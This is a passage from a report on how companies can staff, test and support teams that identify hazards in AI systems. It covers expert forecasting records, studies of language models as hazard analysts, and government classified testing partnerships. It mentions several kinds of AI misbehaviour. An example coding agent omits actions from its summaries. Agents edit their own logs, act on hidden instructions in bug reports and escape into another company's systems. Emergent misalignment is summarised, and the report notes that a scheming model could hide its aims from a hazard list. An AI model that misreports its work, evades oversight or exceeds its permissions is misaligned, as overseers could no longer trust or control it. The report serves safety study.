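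More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on companies to bring in several evaluation organisations, each with deep expertise in its own area of risk. It also calls on companies to encourage the evaluators to share where their conclusions differ. This sharing is important because specialist organisations working separately could cover each field very well and still miss hazards that fall between fields.

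### A competence table for a software agent

The company with the bug-fixing agent could list the expertise it needs as follows. The levels come from the British Blue Book, and the entries are invented.

| Hazard area | Competence | Level | Evidence accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Can say what stops most would-be attackers and whether the agent makes it easier | Expert | Past threat assessments; another specialist's interview about an unfamiliar case | Outside biosecurity analyst hired; nobody covers chemistry |
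| Attacks using the agent or aimed at it | Can find and exploit a flaw that nobody has published | Expert | Flaws credited to the person in the past two years; an observed exercise | None |
| Customers' networks | Can trace what each permission lets the agent reach and how long a fault would go unnoticed | Practitioner | Records of incidents the person handled; a walk-through of one of them | Candidate knows only the company's own network |
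| Training and testing | Can explain how the agent could score well without doing the job | Expert | Finds cheating that an assessor has planted in test logs | Best candidate helped to train this agent |
| Effects on users | Can predict when people will stop checking work that is usually right | Practitioner | Studies of people using automated tools; an interview about this product | Nobody yet |
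| People outside the contract | Can describe what the agent's mistakes would do to them | Not applicable | Current first-hand experience | One volunteer software maintainer; no customers' clients |
| Hazards between areas | Can follow a hazard through people, software and the model | Expert in the method, supervised practitioner in AI | A past analysis of a complex system; an observed session | Candidate comes from the railways and is new to AI |

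The biological row may matter even though the company's customers are programmers, because the model behind the agent may know a good deal of biology, and an agent that can run any program can run scientific software. A biosecurity analyst could tell the company within a few days whether it does. If it does, the analyst may need restricted information, which would require a clearance.

The evidence required is deliberately more demanding than the Code's examples. An applicant with a doctorate in computer security and three years in the industry would satisfy two of those examples but might never have found an unpublished flaw. Setting a level of expertise for the volunteer maintainer would make little sense, because the company wants to know what it is like to receive hundreds of automated corrections a week, and anyone who receives them is qualified to describe it.

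The gaps need different remedies. The training specialist can still take part if a second specialist, from another project, attends the same sessions and challenges the answers. The railway engineer can learn how the agent was trained by working with the second specialist. The company should hire a human factors specialist before the sessions on users begin. If it can't find a chemist in time, it should note in the safety case that the team lacked one.

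Finally, the company can test the table on a few imagined hazards by checking that someone listed would know about each step. In the password example, the security specialist covers the hidden instructions and the training specialist covers the incomplete summary. The remaining step depends on what the customers' engineers read, and the network specialist has only worked inside the company. That gap looked minor in the table but now appears to be one of the most urgent. The company could ask two customers to lend it an engineer who is regularly on call at night.

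## Testing whether experts can find AI hazards

A competence table shows who is supposed to know about each kind of hazard. Whether those people would actually find one is harder to test, because AI has no long record of accidents to check them against. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. However, the two define incidents differently, the OECD's monitor can count one incident several times as new articles appear, and many harms go unreported. A list of harms that reached the news also can't show who would have foreseen one that hasn't happened, such as an AI-assisted epidemic.

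Credentials in machine learning don't show that someone can find AI hazards. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. To find a hazard, a team has to know the field, predict what a model will be able to do, and imagine how that could lead to harm. Researchers have measured knowledge and prediction fairly often, but have hardly measured the ability to imagine harms.

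### Knowing the field

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, contains questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Experts averaged 22.2%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except colleagues and large language models (LLMs).

That score sounds worse than it is, because each question offers four to ten statements and a candidate must identify all the true ones to get the mark. On a question with ten statements, a virologist with an 86% chance of judging each one correctly would get the mark only about 22% of the time.

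The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model called Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for experts. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without. If a company gives candidates such a test to do at home, their scores may therefore mainly reflect whether they used an LLM.

The test is a reasonable way to choose a virologist to judge a model's laboratory advice. A good score is much weaker evidence that the virologist will find hazards, because each question begins by describing what has gone wrong, while a hazard identification team has to notice the problem itself.

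### Predicting what models will do

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to estimate the risk of human-caused epidemics. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that one would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

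The forecast about capability was wrong by more than five years, but the forecast about risk is almost impossible to score. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will hardly favour either estimate, because the probability of that outcome was 99.7% on one and 98.5% on the other.

Experts made the opposite mistake about how much AI helps in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the results were known, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts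 and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst at forecasting, mostly because they overestimated beginners' abilities. Their forecast was more than four times too high even for the group without LLMs. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues call the differences between the groups somewhat noisy. The trial's results are also uncertain because only nine people completed the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success about 1.4 times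 as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts about general AI progress with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

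Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and forecasters did better in other records. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test and therefore relevant to AI hazards, on which forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

Superforecasters did best on the laboratory trial and worst on AI progress. This may just be because they tend to expect little change, which makes them more accurate when a new tool makes little difference but less accurate when it improves quickly. A company should therefore choose forecasters for their record on the kind of question it needs answered, and combine their forecasts. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts,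 according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Imagining a route to harm

A small survey comes close to measuring whether experts can foresee a new kind of hazard. Researchers had trained language models further on insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a result now called emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the researchers asked experts to predict the outcome. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the experts did not expect it and that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it.

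How badly the experts did depends on how strong the effect is. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on data such as bad medical advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A reader objected that bad medical advice is close to other bad advice, and that the original experiment, which went from code to advice, produced misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. If so, the experts failed to predict a fairly weak effect. They also had an advantage over a hazard identification team, because somebody had already told them which experiment to think about.

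Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, looked at which risks people list without such prompting. They compared 2,863 risks from developers' descriptions of their models with risks identified by researchers and with the AI Incident Database. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both developers and researchers gave them too little attention. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. However, 96% of the risk sections in the developers' descriptions were exact copies of others, so many developers probably hadn't tried to identify risks themselves.

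### Replaying an incident with the outcome hidden

A company can test an expert's imagination more directly by giving them a description of a system that later failed and seeing whether they find the hazard on their own. The earlier test for facilitators also used an incident, but to see how they ran a session.

1. An assessor chooses five incidents that the candidate cannot have heard of, preferably from unpublished company records.
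2. Someone who does not know what went wrong prepares each description from documents written before the incident. Otherwise hindsight will affect which details it includes.
3. The candidate has two hours per incident to list hazards, and names the part of the system, the sequence of events and who would be harmed.
4. Two markers separately compare the list with the real sequence, which the assessor has already divided into steps.

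Specialists should be able to pass the test without foreseeing every step. In the earlier example of the stolen passwords, a security specialist would pass if they described the hidden instructions and the theft, even without knowing that the agent's summaries leave things out.

A reasonable pass mark is three incidents out of five. Results from hospitals suggest this is fairly demanding. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, teams that had studied the use of two antibiotics listed the type of failure behind 13 of 22 incidents examined later, or 59%. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses. A radiotherapy centre's analysis anticipated 25 of 38 incidents, or 66%, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*.

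The main weakness of testing candidates on past incidents is that each incident is only one of the things that could have gone wrong. A candidate may list four serious hazards that never caused harm and miss the one that did. The markers should record the hazards that never caused harm separately and ask another specialist whether they are real. Suitable incidents are also scarce. The escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems would be an excellent case, but any qualified candidate has probably read about it.

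### Planting known hazards in a description

An assessor who has no suitable incidents can create hazards by changing the description of a real system. For the bug-fixing agent, the assessor might let the agent edit its own logs, reward it for closing reports quickly, or give two customers the same password store. A second specialist checks that each change really creates a hazard and that the wording does not reveal it.

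The test could contain 20 planted hazards, and the candidate could have a day to submit a list of up to 40 entries. Without this limit, a candidate could pass by listing everything that might go wrong. A pass mark of 12 would be close to what the hospital teams achieved. A test with fewer hazards would be less reliable. A weak candidate with a 40% chance of finding each hazard would pass a ten-hazard test with a pass mark of six about one time in six, but would pass the 20-hazard test only about one time in 18.

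A test that uses planted hazards is easy to repeat and gives every candidate the same task. But it favours people who have read the same papers as the assessor, because the assessor can only plant hazards that somebody already knows about. A candidate could find every planted hazard and still be no better than anyone else at finding a new kind of hazard.

The survey on emergent misalignment suggests a way to reduce this bias. AI companies often have experimental results they have not yet published. An assessor could describe several of these experiments, including some with unremarkable results, and ask candidates what might go wrong in each. Because the results are unpublished, candidates could not pass by remembering the literature. The company would need to trust the candidates with confidential work. It may also have few surprising results at any one time, so a reasonable requirement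 is that a candidate anticipates at least one in three of them. That figure is a guess until companies have tried the test.

### Scoring dated predictions

Prediction is the easiest of these skills to score. Before the company tests a new model, each expert gives a probability for each of 20 outcomes that the company will know within three months, such as whether the model will complete a certain task without help. The assessor squares the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and averages the results. The average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An expert who always says 50% scores 0.25.

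The expert should at least forecast as well as a simple rule that extends the recent trend, but individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either this rule or one that assumed no change. The company could also compare experts with AI forecasters, which now roughly match superforecasters according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If an expert can't match the trend rule, the company should use it to estimate capabilities and rely on the expert for knowledge of the field.

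Twenty predictions about one model provide less information than they appear to, because an unexpectedly good model will make most of them wrong at once. It is better to spread them over several releases. A forecaster who is accurate on short-term questions may also still be wrong about catastrophe, since the tournament found no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks to humanity. Many social hazards depend on politics, the economy and culture, and *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a worse record on these subjects.

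### Comparing a team's list with later incidents

The final test uses the team's real work. The company stores a dated copy of the hazard list. Every six months, someone who did not help write the list collects incidents and near misses involving the system and similar products, and checks whether each one was on the stored copy.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a match. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to investors. When risks were sorted into 24 types, half of the incidents were of a type the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing. That share fell to 42% with seven broad categories, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match. The comparison shows how a company could improve its result by making its entries vaguer,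 but it doesn't measure how well anyone searched for hazards, because these were legal filings about risks that matter to investors.

A hazard on the team's list should count as matching an incident only if both involve the same part of the system and the same sequence of events. The team could pass if its list covered 60% of incidents and every incident that caused serious harm. A team that fails has to find out why before it studies another product.

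Comparing the hazards a team identified with the incidents that later occur is the most realistic of the tests, but the result comes late, often after somebody has been harmed. The comparison also leaves out hazards that the company removed because the team found them, and it will almost never include a catastrophe. A team could therefore anticipate every incident for five years without considering the most important hazard.

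### When a test result expires

Parts of an expert's knowledge go out of date at different rates. A virus will behave much the same in a dish five years from now, but the forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected about AI and virology went out of date within months. Evidence also ages, and an analyst who relies on the laboratory trial in December 2026 is describing models from mid-2025.

A company should therefore record which model and tools each test covered, as well as the date. Suppose an expert passes a test on a coding agent that needs approval for every change. If customers can then switch approval off, the result no longer covers the product, even if it is only three weeks old. Any of the following should trigger a reassessment:

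- In ten numerical predictions with 90% ranges, three or more results fall outside the expert's range. This would happen to a well-calibrated expert only about 7% of the time if the questions were independent.
- The product gains a tool, a permission or a group of users that the test did not include.
- An incident or near miss happens in a way that nobody on the team had listed.
- Researchers publish a result in the expert's field that the expert had not thought possible.
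- The expert has not worked directly with a current model for three months.

The reassessment can be short, perhaps half a day with one new incident, a few newly planted hazards and a review of past predictions. It should show experts what they got wrong, since feedback seems to help at least some of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Todd reports that his own forecasts improved once he identified two mistakes in how he extended trends.

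An expert who fails the test does not have to leave the team. A virologist whose knowledge of AI models is out of date can still explain which laboratory steps usually go wrong, as long as someone else estimates how much a model would help with those steps.

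## Using AI models as analysts

When a team has no chemist, or its experts' knowledge of AI is out of date, a language model can supply some of the missing knowledge. In the earlier HAZOP example, the team had no suggestions for what else might happen in the pipe while material A moves through it. A model given the chemical's name and the steel grade would probably suggest corrosion within seconds, but it would need the inspection records to identify that this particular pipe was already thin.

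Engineers use models to draft entries, extend lists that people have written, and criticise finished work. Drafting with models suits methods that work through a grid of combinations. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to software that contains language models, and reports that models were effective at following the STPA checklist. The checklist covers whether each action could be absent, wrong, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of action and failure type. The model must either fill each slot or explain why nothing applies, so it cannot skip any.

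However, the model also writes the system description from which the tool builds the grid. If the description leaves out the night-shift operator, the grid has no slots for that operator's mistakes. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes an assistant with checkpoints where engineers can review its work, starting with the system description.

### How models' lists compare with experts'

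In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the piping diagram of one process and compared the resulting worksheets with an expert's. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. HAZOP entries use such standard wording that a wrong scenario can look much like a right one, so similarity is a poor measure of quality here. The models were from GPT-4o's generation, and current ones would probably do better.

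For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial workshops, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, received a description of the traffic situation and had to say what could happen and who was at risk. Another model scored their answers from 0 to 1 for agreement with those of certified safety engineers. Most scores for naming the people at risk were above 0.9, but the best score for describing the chain of events was only 0.2.

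The models tended to leave out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight urban road and gave no distance. But the scenario Wu and colleagues print for this case does not mention a slope, so the engineers may have had information that the model was not given.

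The models were also poor at rating risk. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their best score for the final safety class was 0.261, compared with 0.171 for a few simple rules. Asking models to write out their reasoning raised the share of cases they wrongly put in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, from 14.9% to 41.0%. Rating comes after hazard identification, but a team that trusts such ratings could find a hazard and then drop it.

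*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a hazard identification team needs, because it tested whether models could add to experts' lists of failure modes for radiotherapy software. Experts had already analysed the software twice, and the larger analysis had 290 failure modes. Physicists, developers and quality engineers who knew the software then prompted four models for more. The models made 190 suggestions. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes.

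The experts themselves rated three of the 79 failures as high-risk. The worst was that staff might skip a quality check because they assumed that the software or a colleague had done it. An earlier analysis had already listed a skipped quality check, though Nair and colleagues argue that the cause was different. The study is good evidence that models can help extend a list, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the models. It had no comparison group of experts who searched again without a model, and a third search by people who knew the software well might have found new failures anyway.

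The models' average risk score was about three times the experts'. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated cybersecurity risks lower than senior experts did, so a company can't correct for the difference by dividing the models' scores by three.

There is less evidence on models as critics. Researchers have used them to write defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim in a safety case. Two safety experts who reviewed one set of defeaters agreed little about their quality, according to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), so even defining a good result is hard. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) examines 271 problems in statistical analyses that human reviewers found but four AI agents all missed. Some concerned whether the conclusions followed from the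 evidence, and others required subject knowledge that was not in the code. A critic of a safety case needs to notice both kinds of problem.

### The competence shadow

A model's draft may also affect what people find. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

- domain knowledge, such as how a system works and how failures spread
- expertise in standards
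- operational experience of how systems really fail
- understanding of context, such as who will use the product and where
- judgement about risk, formed by seeing how past predictions turned out

Siddique considers models strong on standards and documents but weak on the last three. For example, a model's hazard list for a robot that cares for elderly people might cover collisions and mechanical faults but miss how someone with dementia would react to the robot. Siddique worries that an engineer who reads this list first will miss it too. He calls this narrowing of human reasoning the competence shadow and attributes it to four mechanisms. The engineer thinks in the list's categories, spends most of the time checking its entries, and doubts any hazard that isn't on it. Managers who have seen the model finish in minutes also allow less time for the analysis.

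Siddique claims that these effects multiply. Let *m* be the share of hazards that the model finds, *h* the share that a person working alone would find, and *s* the fraction of this ability that the person keeps when reviewing a draft. With one reviewer, his formula is:

share found = m + (1 − m) × s × h

Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which the model finds 65 and a person working alone would find 85. The table applies Siddique's example values one after another.

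| Effect of the draft | Fraction of ability kept | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95 |
| Reviewer thinks in its categories | 0.8 | 89 |
| Reviewer mostly checks its entries | 0.3 | 72 |
| Reviewer doubts hazards it lacks | 0.7 | 70 |
| Managers allow less time | 0.6 | 68 |

Multiplying the four fractions gives an *s* of about 0.10. An unaffected reviewer would find about 30 of the 35 hazards the model missed, but this reviewer finds only three. Together, the model and the reviewer find 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the reviewer would have found alone.

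The five dimensions and the formula are theoretical, and Siddique states that nobody has measured the four fractions in safety engineering. But research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, supports the direction of the effect. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability.

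The formula assumes that the effects multiply, which may exaggerate the loss. A hazard outside the draft's categories may also be one that the reviewer would have doubted, in which case the formula counts one loss twice. It also assumes that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards, although people usually find the obvious ones early.

Some of Siddique's numbers also need correcting. He says that a draft does no harm in this example if the model finds at least 74% of the hazards, but his formula gives 84%. He compares the 68% for one person reviewing a draft with 88% for three people and a model who work separately and then combine their lists. Three people reviewing a draft would find 73%. For one person and a model working separately, his formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% the person finds alone. That can't be right, since adding a second list removes nothing from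 the first. Siddique may still be right that separate work is better, but a safety case should not rely on these percentages.

A company could measure *s* for its own staff with the planted hazards described earlier. It would give one group of engineers a system description with 20 planted hazards, and another group the same description plus a model's draft that omits all 20. If the first group finds 12 on average and the second finds 6, *s* is 0.5. In Siddique's example, the draft does harm whenever *s* is below about 0.67.

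### Who should go first

The best evidence on whether people should see a model's opinion before or after giving their own comes from medicine. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the model's. The three-point difference between the groups could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. But the clinicians who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

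This is consistent with Siddique's formula, although it seems to contradict him. The model alone scored higher than the clinicians did without it, so its draft would help even a reviewer who added almost nothing. The clinicians also had to give only three possible diagnoses for each case, whereas a hazard list has no fixed length and the missing entries matter most.

The trial also found that when people went first, the model tended to copy them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% when it had not. Telling the model to ignore the clinician's answer did not always work.

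*Timing Matters* (2025) compared working alone first with using a model from the start, on a task more like listing hazards. Sixty people listed arguments for a given claim with the help of GPT-4. Those who started alone listed 5.6 on average and those who used the model from the start listed 3.9, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The people who started alone also had to write three arguments before they could use the model, which may itself have raised their total. Their arguments overlapped less with the model's but were no more varied.

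Having the model draft first makes most sense for routine parts of a system, where it is likely to find more hazards than a tired engineer would. People should list hazards first where these depend on local knowledge, such as which alarms the night shift ignores. Their lists also record what they knew without the model's help, and a company needs that record if it wants to use their competence as evidence.

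A company can use a model at two points in the same study. If team members write their own hazard lists before the first meeting, a model can write one at the same time from the same description, without access to theirs. The facilitator then combines the lists and notes who or what raised each hazard first. Next, the company can give the combined list to the model in a new session and ask what is missing. This adds little time, as long as managers don't shorten the study because a model is involved.

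### When the model examines itself

An AI company may want to use its own model to look for hazards in that model or a closely related one, but the model may share the faults it is meant to find. In the earlier example of the stolen passwords, training had rewarded the bug-fixing agent for tidy summaries, so it left out what else it had done. If the company asks the same model to list the agent's hazards, the model may treat short summaries as good style and not list them as a hazard.

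Using another developer's model reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three developers made forecasts on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models reviewing cancer research papers mostly pointed out the same limitations as one another, while experts pointed out different ones. A second model therefore adds less than a second expert of similar ability. If two models' lists overlap heavily, the capture-recapture formula will also make the combined list look far more complete than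 it is.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. More capable models will probably each find more hazards, but people may rely on them more just as the hazards the models miss become harder to notice.

Models are also bad at correcting themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, meaning that models fail to correct errors in their own output that they can correct when someone else makes them. Presenting a model's hazard list to it as somebody else's work may therefore help, but not with hazards that the model cannot recognise at all.

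Tetteh and colleagues had their hazard analysis tool analyse its own design, then scored it on how many of 29 safety principles it recovered, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. A strong pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. But the principles came from the researchers' own analysis of such tools, so the score can't reveal a hazard that their analysis missed. Twenty-one of the principles concern the analysis that the tool writes, such as not making things up, and the other eight concern the software and procedures around the model. Recovering general rules like these is probably much easier than finding an unwanted habit that a particular model acquired in training.

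Some evidence suggests that models can fairly judge other models from their own family. Wu and colleagues had a Qwen model and GPT-5.5 score answers from two other Qwen models, and both sets of scores correlated about equally well with experts' ratings. However, a correlation would not reveal whether a judge had raised all scores for models in its family by the same small amount.

A model's contribution can count as competent if the company has tested that version on the task, for example with planted hazards in each field. The company needs to test each new version again. A model's contribution should not count as independent when it examines itself or a closely related model, because its judgement comes from the same training as the behaviour it is judging. The model has no financial interest in the result, but the company that wants to release the product chooses its prompts. A scheming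 model might also leave its own aims off the list of hazards.

The company should still investigate any hazard that such a model raises, because people can check whether it is real. If the model raises none, that is very weak evidence that none exist. A team without a chemist should therefore record chemistry as a gap in the safety case, even if the model has looked for chemical hazards and found none.

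## Access to classified and restricted threat knowledge

A company can hire a chemist for its hazard identification team, but not one who is free to discuss classified weapons research. Governments keep the details of weapons secret, along with much of what they know about the hacking abilities of other states. People who find a vulnerability in software or encryption usually tell only those who can fix it, at least until the fix is ready. A team that relies on open sources can guess that such secrets exist, but it may be unable to tell whether a model would make any of them more dangerous.

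Sometimes the team would also need access to a classified system. According to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran tests in which the company's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government computers. Establishing this required running the model on those computers or a close copy. The public knows about the tests only because an official spoke anonymously to a reporter.

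To see classified information, a person must have a security clearance and need that particular information for their work. A clearance is a government's decision to trust someone with secrets up to a certain level. Governments generally clear only their own citizens, after a background check that can take months.

### What government partnerships have delivered

The partnership with the clearest public result is between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA staff began testing whether they could get Anthropic's Claude models to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top secret environment. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing the NNSA gave the company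 a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier, a program that flags suspicious conversations.

The NNSA could not reveal secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

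These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one in eleven chance of flagging none of them. In real use, the classifier did wrongly flag some conversations about events in the Middle East, although a second step that reviewed flagged conversations together identified them as harmless.

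Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier protects anything. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to block. The NNSA's year of testing should have shown whether she is right about Claude, but Anthropic's account covers how well the classifier works and not what the testers got out of the model. Her argument is also weaker for models that can work out information missing from their training data, as recent discoveries in cryptography suggest some can.

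Testing by other US agencies has grown but become less visible. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact for companies that want their models tested, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

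The announcement contains no results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Department of Commerce removed a section of its website about the agreements the same month, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a report that officials paused publication while they put a new executive order into effect.

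That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The White House finalised the arrangements in August but did not disclose the document or the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Both were still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

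The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but the scheme may be stricter in practice than it looks. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

The UK AI Security Institute has typically tested new models before their release. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior official explained that "they're American companies", according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a newspaper report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

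Companies may soon need more cleared staff of their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the NSA is considering rules that could require clearances for AI work on cryptography and let the agency see the findings first. In the nuclear project, the NNSA's own staff handled the secrets. Anthropic now lists the classifier among its past projects with the Department of Energy.

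Since these arrangements change from month to month, an agreement with a government body is weak evidence in a safety case. It shows only that the body could have tested a model. The developer should state which version the body tested, when, and for what.

### Three ways to use secret knowledge

Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent wants to know whether state-backed attackers would exploit the agent. It could put a security specialist who holds a clearance on the main team. The specialist would hear everything the other members know about the agent and could combine it with classified knowledge. Combining the two is useful for finding hazards that no single field covers.

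The cleared specialist can't explain anything secret to the rest of the team. If the team is about to dismiss the danger of hidden instructions in bug reports, the specialist can ask to keep the row open but not say why, and even the request might give something away. A cautious specialist may therefore say nothing. The minutes will contain either an unexplained objection or none, so nobody can check the specialist's judgement later unless the specialist also files a classified note for another cleared person to read. The company could instead get everyone cleared and meet in a secure room, but it would lose the members who can't get a clearance.

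A separate cleared group avoids some of these problems. The company sends the group the agent and a full description of it. Members can speak freely and keep complete minutes on secure premises, and they return only conclusions that the government has approved for release. One such conclusion might be that the agent should never act on reports from unverified accounts.

The company would then know what to do but not why. If its engineers later let the agent read customers' emails, they could not tell whether the same danger applies there. Anthropic was in a similar position with the NNSA's list. It could build a classifier from the list but could not know what the NNSA had left out. The company can test whether following the advice has the intended effect, but it would need a second cleared group to repeat the search in order to check the search itself.

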